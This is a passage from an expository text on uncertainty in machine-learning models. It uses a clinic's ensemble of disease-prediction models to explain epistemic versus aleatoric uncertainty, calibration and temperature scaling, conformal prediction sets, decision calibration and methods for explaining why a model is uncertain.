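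When the researchers shrank the images to as small as 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should. The epistemic estimate generally stayed near zero. In another test, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Two standard methods gave very different estimates for these unfamiliar shapes. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the added uncertainty was epistemic, while with the ensemble both parts rose. The Laplace approximation's total was also about five times the ensemble's.

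Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a much broader comparison on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. None of the methods they tested produced a pair of estimates that separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues report that the rank correlations between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. At the upper end, sorting the images by either estimate would put them in almost the same order.

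The estimates could be correct and still be highly correlated, because rare cases could also be the most ambiguous ones. Tasks that ought to favour one estimate provide better evidence. The two estimates were about equally useful for detecting unfamiliar images, which ought to favour the epistemic estimate, and for predicting disagreement among human labellers, which ought to favour the aleatoric one. Someone who already had one estimate would therefore have gained little from the other.

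Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be split exactly. Part of their case is an analysis by Gruber and colleagues of the prediction interval in linear regression, whose width is not the sum of a noise part and an estimation part. In the earlier example of hospital stays, the aleatoric standard deviation is 3 days and the epistemic one is 2 days, but the total is 3.6 days rather than 5 because only the variances add. The argument therefore applies to adding widths, not to splitting the variance. Noise also makes models harder to learn, and this problem is less avoidable. In linear regression with a fixed set of patients, doubling the standard deviation of the noise also doubles that of the estimation error.

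There is a case for keeping the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove that mutual information vanishes as the training data grow, and that the aleatoric part approaches the true entropy of the outcome. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true process and that training finds the right parameters. It supports the split where data are plentiful, but a clinic worries about patient B because they are not. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are still useful for saying roughly what an estimate is for, especially when developers choose new training cases, but they ask anyone who uses the words to define them and name the task.

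### What five members can express

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the correlation follows from arithmetic alone. If all five of the clinic's models are certain, the aleatoric part is zero. The models can then split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, so the epistemic part can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any value in between requires at least one model to be less than certain, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

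For patient D, four models predict disease with a probability of 1 and a fifth predicts it with a probability of 0.9. The average prediction is 0.98, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits. Only the fifth model's prediction has nonzero entropy, 0.469 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.469 / 5 = 0.094 bits and the epistemic part is 0.048 bits.

D's aleatoric part is as small as it can be for five predictions with a total of 0.141 bits, so its size doesn't show that D's remaining uncertainty is mostly chance, as the doctor might conclude. With 50 models, 49 could give 1 and one could give 0. The average would again be 0.98, but all of the 0.141 bits would be epistemic. If four of five models give a probability of 1, the aleatoric part stays larger than the epistemic part until the fifth model's probability falls to about 0.63, whatever the reason for the lower probability.

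Christensen and colleagues call the combinations that a finite set of members cannot produce the infeasible region. They show that it lies where the aleatoric part is below log(2)/N (1/N bits) for N members. Below that limit, the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot vary independently. The limit is 0.2 bits for five members and 0.02 bits for 50. The aleatoric part is above both limits for Patient B, at 0.43 bits, but not for patients about whom nearly every model is confident. The exact shape of the region's boundary is proved only for two outcomes. For more than two, it is a conjecture, though results from simulations and trained networks are consistent with it.

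A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information on average. If half the models in a very large collection give B a risk of 0.05 and half give 0.95, their mutual information is 0.71 bits. Two models drawn at random agree half the time, so the average estimate from a pair is only 0.36 bits. With five models, it is 0.58 bits. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with a jackknife, which recalculates total uncertainty with each member left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. The correction works better for averages over many cases than for one patient. For B's five predictions, it gives a total uncertainty of 1.12 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two outcomes.

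Christensen and colleagues then trained ensembles of different sizes on digits and small photographs, leaving three of the ten categories out of training to serve as unfamiliar images. With larger ensembles, both estimates identified the unfamiliar images better, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty rose. There was no clear trend in how closely the two estimates were related.

### Why larger networks report less epistemic uncertainty

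The same researchers varied the size of the networks from about 4 million to 41 million weights. As networks grew, accuracy improved and both kinds of measured uncertainty fell, but the epistemic part fell faster. In the largest networks it made up only about 20% of the total. The aleatoric estimate was often better for detecting unfamiliar images than the epistemic one, although epistemic uncertainty is the kind expected to indicate unfamiliarity.

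Fellaji and Pennerath described this effect in 2024 as an "epistemic uncertainty hole". According to Christensen and colleagues, Fellaji and Pennerath found that epistemic uncertainty became small in large models even when there was little training data. Epistemic uncertainty about B should be very high when a large network has been trained on few patients like B, so shrinking disagreement then looks like a fault in the estimate.

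Kirsch proposed in 2025 that a large network already works like an ensemble because it averages over many smaller networks inside it. Separately trained large networks would therefore differ less from one another. If each of the clinic's models were the average of ten independent ones with B's spread, the standard deviation between models would fall from 0.40 to 0.13, and the mutual information from 0.57 to about 0.05 bits, even though the clinic would know no more about B. Kirsch's experiments with ensembles of ensembles and with wider networks fit this account.

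Christensen and colleagues suggest their boundary as a further cause of the decline. Larger networks make more predictions close to certainty, and for these predictions a small ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty has to exceed its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A clinic could lessen this effect by adding members to the ensemble, but that would not undo the averaging inside each network. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the boundary explains the whole decline, and their experiments do not show how much it contributes. Some of the decline may also be genuine, since the larger networks were more accurate and better at recognizing unfamiliar images.

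### When more data do not reduce it

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition can contradict mutual information. Young's example uses coin flips, but the same problem can arise in a clinic. Suppose all the training records come from adults with a certain symptom. Half of them have a disease, and nothing in their records predicts which half. Among children with the same symptom, either all have the disease or none do, and nobody knows which.

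For a child, the right prediction is 0.5. The mutual information is 1 bit, because knowing the hidden fact about children would remove all the uncertainty. Another million adult records would leave it at 1 bit, but a single child's diagnosis would reduce it to zero. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the usual measure, even though more of the usual data would not reduce it. Young proposes dividing uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would reduce.

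Real training data often include a few cases of the rare kind, and Young calculates how slowly these reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one training patient in 1,000 is a child, and the hidden fact predicts a child's outcome 90% of the time. Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 patients.

New information can even raise the epistemic part. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease, and a laboratory test comes back positive. A positive result means disease under one protocol and no disease under another, and the doctor considers it equally likely that the laboratory used either one. Before the result, knowing the protocol would not have helped with the diagnosis, so the entire bit of uncertainty was aleatoric. After the result, the probability of disease is still 50%, but knowing the protocol would settle the diagnosis,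 so the entire bit is epistemic.

The obvious defence is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this concedes the point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data someone can collect. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a similar view from engineering, in which Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat the labels as the modeller's way of saying which uncertainties to try to reduce. Guilhoto and colleagues' theorem is also consistent with the example, because it requires data that can identify the right model, and adult records can never do that for children. Young's objection matters most for software that responds to a high epistemic figure by requesting more cases from the usual source, which would waste money in the clinic's example.

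Young also argues that disagreement within an ensemble depends on how it is trained rather than on the true epistemic uncertainty. In a noisy version of the example, the correct value was 0.53 bits. Disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because each network had learned to give the best single answer, 0.5. This result applies to networks trained across many simulated problems, where hedging is the best policy. For linear models fitted to one dataset with more weights than cases, Young proves that disagreement depends on the spread of the random starting weights, as it did for the rare symptom, and can therefore be too large or too small. Most deep ensembles fall between these two cases, and the proofs do not show how large their errors are.

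### Other measures of disagreement

The choice between variance and mutual information seems to matter little for sorting cases. Sale and colleagues compared mutual information with the sum of the variances for each outcome, using ensembles of five networks. They trained one ensemble to recognize clothing and then gave it handwritten digits or Japanese characters. They trained another to recognize photographs of objects and then gave it house numbers. The two measures differed by at most 1.3 percentage points in their chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one. The separate variances also show which outcome the models disagree about, which can help explain individual cases.

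Epistemic variance can miss disagreement between models when the outcome is a number. Suppose one model predicts a hospital stay from a bell curve with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 5, and another predicts that half of such patients stay 5 days and half 15. Both predictions have the same mean and variance, so the epistemic variance is zero, even though hospital staff would plan differently for each. Mutual information reflects the difference, as Guilhoto and colleagues point out, but it has no simple formula for such predictions. They derived a lower bound that software can compute and used it to choose new training cases. On three benchmarks, this bound matched or beat every alternative they tried, including variance.

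In 2023, Schweighofer and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the mean KL divergence over all pairs of members, instead of comparing each member with their average. The limits that Christensen and colleagues derived do not apply to it, but it has no upper limit of its own. The table compares it with the other measures for the clinic's four patients.

| Patient | Predictions | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Range |
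|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.162 | 1.53 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| C | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.002 | infinite | 0.9 to 1 |

For patient D the pairwise measure is infinite, because four models give a probability of 0 to an outcome that the fifth gives 10%. Limiting the probabilities to a range just inside 0 and 1 would make the measure finite, but D's score would then depend on the limits chosen. Mutual information and variance are both much lower for D than for B, which fits the predictions better.

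The last column is the simplest example of a credal set, a set of probabilities that one treats as possible without saying how likely each is. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue for such sets on the grounds that a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance. For example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack is 1 in 52, but someone might quote the same odds for a pack that may have missing or duplicate cards, despite knowing much less about it. A Bayesian would answer with a distribution over possible packs, but Manchingal and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell a lack of evidence from weak evidence.

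In a comparison on small photographs, four methods based on sets or intervals detected unfamiliar images better and more consistently than the Bayesian methods and ensembles. This result is encouraging, but it comes from advocates of the approach. The comparison also tested whole training methods rather than the measure alone, so a range calculated from an existing ensemble might not have the same advantage.

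A range also discards information that the other measures use. B and C have almost the same range, although most of B's models are confident and most of C's are not. One outlying model can set the width, and adding models can widen the range but never narrow it. When a doctor has to act, someone must turn the range into a single probability. Manchingal and colleagues describe taking the centre of the set, which for patient B is 0.5.

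## How stated confidence is made to match observed accuracy

When the doctor has to act on patient B, she uses the average probability, 0.5, and no measure of disagreement shows whether that number is accurate. The clinic can find out only by comparing predictions with outcomes for many patients. Let f(x) be the probability of disease that the software gives a patient with record x, and let Y be 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest. The software is perfectly calibrated, with stated probabilities that match observed frequencies, if

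P(Y = 1 | f(X) = b) = b

for every probability b that it gives. When there are more than two outcomes, researchers often check only the highest probability, called the confidence, against the share of cases in which the top answer was right.

### A reliability table

Suppose the clinic follows up 100 patients, and the software gave each of them one of three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Patients | Had the disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
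|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The software is overconfident, since its high and low probabilities are both too extreme. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the patients:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11

Real software gives almost every patient a different probability, so engineers sort the predictions into bins, and the measured error depends on the bins they choose. Chance also inflates this error. With these group sizes, even perfectly calibrated software would have an average error of about 0.05, because 20 patients with a 50% risk rarely split exactly in half. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes binned estimates as biased.

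A low calibration error also does not make software useful. If the software gave all 100 patients a probability of 0.41, the share who had the disease, its calibration error would be zero, but a doctor could not use it to choose whom to treat. Zollo (2025), in the lecture slides *Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore recommends also using proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. In the 0.1 group, the ten sick patients contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each and the 40 healthy ones 0.01 each, for a total of 8.5. The other groups contribute 5.0 and 7.5, so the score is 21 / 100 = 0.21.

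Giving every patient a probability of 0.41 would score 0.242, which is worse than the miscalibrated software's 0.21. Replacing the software's three probabilities with the observed frequencies would lower its score to 0.193, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.017 of the 0.21. The clinic could reduce the rest only with a model that better separates sick patients from healthy ones.

### Temperature scaling

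Temperature scaling is a simple correction that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017. A classifier first computes a raw score for each category, then converts the list of scores, z, into probabilities with a function called softmax. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T before this conversion:

p = softmax(z / T)

Engineers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on cases held out from training. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a value below 1 makes them more extreme. This temperature acts on a model's output, whereas the temperature of a cold posterior changes how much weight each model gets.

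With two outcomes, the method divides the log-odds by T. The best value for the clinic's 100 patients is about 1.9, which turns 0.9 into 0.76 and 0.1 into 0.24 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The calibration error falls from 0.11 to 0.04. A single constant cannot remove the error entirely here, because the high probabilities need a larger correction than the low ones. Histogram binning, which replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin, could correct both, but it needs enough patients in every bin. With either method, the clinic should test the corrected probabilities on new patients.

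Temperature scaling does not change which category ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The predicted probabilities for patients A and B both stay at 0.5. But if the clinic applies T = 1.9 separately to each of the five models' predictions for B, the four confident predictions move to about 0.18 and 0.82, and the mutual information falls from 0.57 to 0.26 bits. The 0.57 figure may have been too high because the models were overconfident, so a clinic that reports mutual information should also report whether it calibrated the models first.

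Researchers have changed their minds about how much correction networks need. According to Zollo's slides, the 2017 paper found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated, while a later study found no such trade-off. He considers it now generally accepted that networks trained on labelled data are fairly well calibrated on cases like those in their training data.

### What averaging does to calibration

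Averaging calibrated models can produce underconfident predictions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and two models each read a different blood test. Each model gives 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, and each is calibrated. If the tests err independently, a patient with two positive results has a probability of disease of

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

but the average of the two predictions is only 0.8. Each model is right about what its own test shows, but the average ignores the fact that the second test adds evidence.

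Whenever calibrated members disagree, their averaged prediction is underconfident. Let V be the variance between the members' predictions, averaged over patients. The averaged prediction is more accurate than the members are on average, with a Brier score V lower than their mean score. But it is also closer to 0.5, so the Brier score expected from its probabilities is V higher than the members' mean score. Its actual score is therefore 2V lower than its expected score. For the two blood tests, V is 0.029, the expected score is 0.189, and the actual score is 0.131.

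In many ensembles, the members are overconfident, and averaging helps by making their predictions less extreme. If engineers calibrate the members first, averaging can make the combined prediction underconfident. They can correct this by applying temperature scaling to the average. In the blood-test example, T = 0.5 gives the correct probabilities, raising 0.8 to 0.94 and leaving 0.5 unchanged.

### When the patients change

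A correction fitted at one clinic may fail at another. Suppose that software is perfectly calibrated at a clinic where 41% of patients have a disease, and a second clinic uses it where only 10% do. Even if sick patients' records look the same at both clinics, and healthy patients' records do too, only 27% of the patients given a 0.7 probability of disease at the second clinic would be sick.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues drew attention to how such shifts affect calibration. Much of the research that followed used artificially corrupted photographs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, instead studied realistic changes, such as new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples, and chest X-rays from a different patient population. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and compared ten ways of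 correcting the probabilities after training.

For single models, the most effective step was to add irrelevant pictures to the held-out cases used for the correction. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten held-out cases. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones. With these pictures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifts. On several tasks, however, adding the pictures made calibration worse on familiar data, so a clinic that expects few changes in its data might reasonably leave them out.

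Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted data than single models, whichever correction the researchers used. The texture pictures often made ensembles worse. Calibrating the members before averaging gave lower errors on shifted data, while calibrating the average gave lower errors on familiar data in five of the eight tasks. Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, which may explain this difference, since it would offset some of the overconfidence that models show on unfamiliar cases.

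Ensembles of models adapted from large pretrained ones gave the best results overall. But none of these methods guarantees calibration after a change that nobody has measured, and in 2026 Gillis and Trappenberg still listed calibration under shift as an open research direction. A clinic that installs a new scanner needs outcomes for some patients scanned on it before it can know whether the stated probabilities are still accurate.

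### Checking an epistemic figure

The clinic cannot check B's epistemic variance of 0.162 in the same way, because no observed frequency corresponds to it. As with the X-rays earlier, one outcome per patient can show only whether the average is right.

The clinic can still test whether predictions are worse for patients with high epistemic uncertainty, as the researchers did for the men with prostate cancer. This checks whether the uncertainty estimates rank patients correctly, but not whether an estimate of 0.162 should have been 0.05.

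Checking the size of the reported epistemic variance, σ², requires at least two independent labels per case, such as two doctors' readings of the same scan. Let m be the average prediction. Predictions are second-order calibrated if, among all cases given the same m and σ², the true probabilities have mean m and variance σ². The chance that both labels are positive is then m² + σ². The table shows what the clinic should see if its predictions are calibrated in this way.

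| Cases | Both labels positive | Labels differ | Both labels negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like A (m = 0.5, σ² = 0) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Like B (m = 0.5, σ² = 0.162) | 41% | 18% | 41% |

If only 30% of the cases like B had two positive labels, their true variance would be 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the clinic's models would overstate epistemic uncertainty threefold. With 100 doubly labelled cases, the observed percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to tell the two rows apart. A precise estimate would take more cases, and the clinic needs doubly labelled cases for every combination of average and variance it wants to check.

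Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels, which they call higher-order calibration. Two labels per case determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities, and each further label adds detail about their distribution. They tested the method on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people, using half for calibration and half for testing. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as they used more labels per photograph, and using more than two gave a clear gain. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or cropped closely, which people still recognized easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures.

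A calibrated variance σ² also gives a loose range for the true probability. With two labels per case, the range that Ahdritz and colleagues derive for 90% coverage extends √(σ² / 0.1) on either side of the average. For patients like B, this distance is 1.27, so the range includes every possible probability. For a standard deviation of 0.05, the distance would be 0.16.

Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict both labels of a pair, the second one with the first in view. For a patient like A, a first label of "disease" should leave the second prediction at 0.5, since the two labels are as independent as coin tosses. For a patient like B, it should raise the prediction to 0.82, because the first label helps show which kind of patient this is. The epistemic variance is the first prediction times the increase:

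0.5 × (0.824 − 0.5) = 0.162

The network needs pairs of labels in training but not for a new patient, because it can assume a first label and predict the second. Johnson and colleagues proved that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its variance is second-order calibrated, so engineers can check second-order calibration with an ordinary reliability table for pairs. They also trained an ensemble on a large artificial dataset that its networks could not fit everywhere. The networks agreed on a wrong answer, so the ensemble's estimate of its uncertainty was low. A second label can expose this kind of failure.

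Ciosek and colleagues use paired labels to correct an existing ensemble. Their method, second-order Platt scaling, works as follows:

1. Compute m and σ² for each doubly labelled case, and add a little random noise to both.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the first label from the two noisy numbers.
3. Fit another curve that predicts whether both labels are positive.
4. For a new case, report the first curve's value as the corrected average, and the second curve's value minus the square of the first as the corrected variance.

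The noise makes it possible to prove how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it can also give the same record slightly different figures on different runs. Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 artificial data pairs with a deliberately undertrained ensemble, and the correlation between the reported and true variance rose from 0.10 to 0.74.

They also simulated a clinic that can refer borderline patients to specialists. Some patients had a true risk near 0.5, and referring them lost 0.06 on the simulation's scale of benefit. Others had a true risk of 0.12 or 0.88, and referring them gained about 0.23. The ensemble's raw figures ranked the patients correctly but understated the benefit for the second group. When the clinic used these figures and referred only patients with an estimated benefit above roughly 0.06, it referred none of the second group. The corrected figures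 led to nearly ideal referrals.

In a test with real labels, the task was to find items on which two people would disagree. Ranking items by the corrected figures found 46 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 31 for the best alternative and 50 for a perfect ranking. Because the researchers constructed the input scores so that simpler methods would perform poorly, the result shows that the correction can help, but not how much a typical clinic would gain.

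*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a related standard, that reported epistemic uncertainty must match how widely predictions scatter around the truth. Methods that predicted about equally well differed substantially by this standard, so an engineer cannot infer that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well because it predicts well.

All these checks depend on what the labels mean. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may share a mistake, and their agreement would then make a scan look clearer than it is. Outcomes such as death in hospital cannot have a second label. Even a calibrated variance describes all the cases given the same figures as a group, so the software's probability for one patient in that group may be nearly right or badly wrong.

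### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Split conformal prediction avoids the need for accurate probabilities by giving a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. Suppose a clinic wants lists that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, and has 99 diagnosed patients whose records it did not use in training. The procedure is:

1. For each of the 99 patients, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the correct diagnosis.
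2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis.
4. List each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient whose possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 gets a list of one diagnosis, while a patient with 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 gets a list of three.

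The guarantee requires the 99 patients and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new patient's score for the correct diagnosis is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 90 or lower (slightly more if scores can tie). The clinic therefore uses the 90th-lowest of the 99 scores as its threshold, because the new score falls at or below it exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. In general, for n held-out cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

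The guarantee holds even if the software is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although poor software produces longer lists. But it requires the patients to be exchangeable, so a new scanner or a different mix of patients can break the guarantee without any visible sign.

The 90% is also an average, and individual groups of patients can do much worse. If nine tenths of patients are adults whose lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and one tenth are children whose lists contain it 45% of the time, the overall rate is

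0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

The clinic's prediction sets would include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients overall but miss it for most children. A doctor who read "90%" as the chance for a particular child would be badly misled. The clinic could run the procedure separately for children if it had enough diagnosed children. Zollo describes another option, adaptive prediction sets, which add diagnoses from most to least likely until their total probability passes a threshold. These tend to make coverage more even across kinds of patients.

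The 90% hit rate is also an average over the possible choices of the 99 held-out patients. The true hit rate varies from one choice to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, or about 1 point with 999 patients.

These lists also do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.85, patients A and B would both get the list "disease, no disease", because the procedure uses only the average probability. A later section covers experiments on whether such lists help people decide.

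### Calibrating for a decision

Some decisions don't require calibration at every probability. Suppose software gives 50 patients a 0.6 probability of having a disease and another 50 a probability of 0.8, and 35 patients in each group have it. The software is miscalibrated, because the observed frequency is 0.7 in both groups. A clinic that treats everyone above 0.5 would treat all 100 patients and correctly expect 70 of them to be sick. The miscalibration therefore causes no error when the clinic plans its budget or compares the harms of treating and not treating.

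Predictions are decision-calibrated if, for a stated set of decision problems, the losses calculated from them match the losses people incur when they act on them. Decision calibration can require less data than full calibration, but it may not hold for decisions outside that set. For example, a second clinic that treats only patients whose predicted probability of illness is above 0.65 would leave the first 50 patients untreated, although 70% of them are sick.

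If a doctor relies only on the software's probability, and that probability is fully calibrated, she can treat every patient above her threshold, and no other rule based on the probability would do better. But most doctors also know things that the software does not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated probabilities can then mislead even a rational person.

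Suppose the software looks for tumours on scans and gives each of 200 patients a tumour probability of either 0.2 or 0.3. Some patients get 0.3 because of a shadow that the doctor, who knows their histories, recognizes as an old scar. She treats patients whose risk is above 0.1. The table shows how many patients in each group have a tumour.

| | Software gives 0.2 | Software gives 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
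| Doctor thinks a tumour unlikely | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Doctor thinks a tumour likely | 8 of 20 (40%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since 45% of the patients she considers likely to have a tumour do have one, compared with 12% of the others. But among the patients she considers unlikely to have a tumour, those to whom the software gives a higher probability are less likely to have one. The best policy is to treat everyone except the 40 patients in the top right cell.

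A sensible doctor would not arrive at this policy from the two judgements alone, because if she treats a patient she considers unlikely to have a tumour when the software's probability is 0.2, she will also treat one when it is 0.3. Treating the extra 40 patients would catch two tumours but mean 38 needless treatments, and she would miss 14 tumours if she treated none of the patients she considers unlikely to have one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even if the software's probability is exactly right given all the data it has.

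Software is called human-aligned if the true risk never falls when either the software's probability or the person's confidence rises. Some sensible policy is then the best one, and small violations of this condition make decisions only slightly worse. Software meets the condition if it is calibrated separately at each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, such software would give the four groups probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.47, and the doctor could simply apply her threshold.

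Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined four tasks in which people made decisions with a classifier's help. People seemed to decide better in tasks where the classifier's confidence was closer to human-aligned. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in other ways. The best probabilities to show may also depend on whether the goal is a good decision now or better unaided judgement later, as in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026).

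To calibrate its software in this way, the clinic would have to record each doctor's estimate before she sees the software's, and follow the patients until it knows who was ill. It would have to repeat this when its doctors change, because a new doctor may recognize different scars.

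## Explaining why a model is uncertain about a case

The doctor can see from a calibrated variance of 0.162 that the models disagree about patient B, but not which part of B's record causes the disagreement. If the cause is a blood value that few training patients had, she could repeat the blood test. If the models are split between two diagnoses with the same treatment, she could start the treatment anyway. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Getting a CLUE* that, in medicine, a warning not to rely on a prediction is more useful if the doctor also learns which features are unusual for the model. They add that an ordinary explanation of a prediction is least trustworthy when the model is uncertain, because the prediction may then depend on the random start of training. They would therefore explain the prediction only when the model is confident, and otherwise explain the uncertainty.

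### The smallest change that would make the model sure

Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), looks for a record similar to the patient's about which the model would be certain. It needs the patient's record x₀, a network with a differentiable measure of uncertainty, and a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained on similar records. One compresses a record into a short code z, and the other turns the code back into a record x(z). The program starts from the patient's code and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimize

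H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

H is the model's uncertainty about the new record, and the distance d is a weighted sum of the changes to the old one. Suppose lowering one blood marker in B's record would cut H from 1 bit to 0.3, with a d of 0.2, and changing B's age as well would cut H to 0.25, with a d of 0.5. The sums of H and d are 0.5 and 0.75, so the program would return the record with only the marker changed. The doctor would see this record next to B's original, with the difference highlighted.

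The autoencoder keeps the search among plausible records. When Antorán and colleagues followed the gradient directly from the pixels of an ambiguous handwritten digit, they got a noisy image that the network was confident about. Searching through the autoencoder instead produced a clean digit with a corrected lower part.

One uncertain record can have several such explanations. In data on criminal reoffending, the model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. Changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the prior conviction made the model certain. So did changing the person to a man aged 25 to 45 while keeping the same charge and conviction. Because any one explanation is only a partial account, *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of records within a fixed distance of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations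 for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a summary for people who audit a whole model. None of these explanations is causal, so the doctor cannot conclude from them that lowering B's marker would help B.

The autoencoder can also be too small to reproduce an unusual feature. In that case, it drops the feature from the record, and the uncertainty falls before the search begins. The explanation then highlights what the autoencoder could not reproduce instead of what made the model uncertain.

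### Dividing the uncertainty among pixels

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, do without an autoencoder. Their method takes an image and an ensemble's predictions for it, and works backwards from the mutual information:

1. Split the mutual information into a share for each category.
2. In each member, pass these shares to the raw scores from which softmax computed the probabilities. Most of a category's share goes to its own score.
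3. Divide each score's share among the pixels, using an existing method that measures how strongly each pixel affects the score.
4. Average the resulting maps over the members.

The output is a heat map whose values add up to the epistemic uncertainty, a property called completeness. If B's record were a scan, the values would sum to 0.57 bits. Completeness is a weak guarantee because a map that gave every pixel an equal share would also have it. All the values are positive by design, so the map cannot show which regions make the model more certain. It also shows which regions contribute to the uncertainty but not what change to them would reduce it. A doctor could see a bright patch on the scan without learning whether the models would be more certain if the shadow there had a sharper edge or were absent.

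### Shapley values on entropy

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Explanations of predictions usually treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy as the payoff instead. A feature's value is then the change in entropy when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

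Suppose a young patient has a positive test.

| What the model knows | Probability of disease | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Patient is young | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Test is positive | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Adding the test result first leaves the entropy at 0.72 bits, while adding it after the patient's age raises the entropy by 0.71 bits. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.36 bits. Age lowers the entropy by 0.44 bits if added first and raises it by 0.28 bits if added second, so its value is −0.08 bits. The two Shapley values add up to 0.28 bits, the total rise in entropy. The same calculation on the probability gives 0.53 for the test and −0.23 for age, so a feature that strongly affects the risk can have little effect on the uncertainty.

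The patient is hard to classify because their age and test result support opposite conclusions. A list with one number per feature cannot show this conflict, and a doctor who read it might attribute the uncertainty to the test alone.

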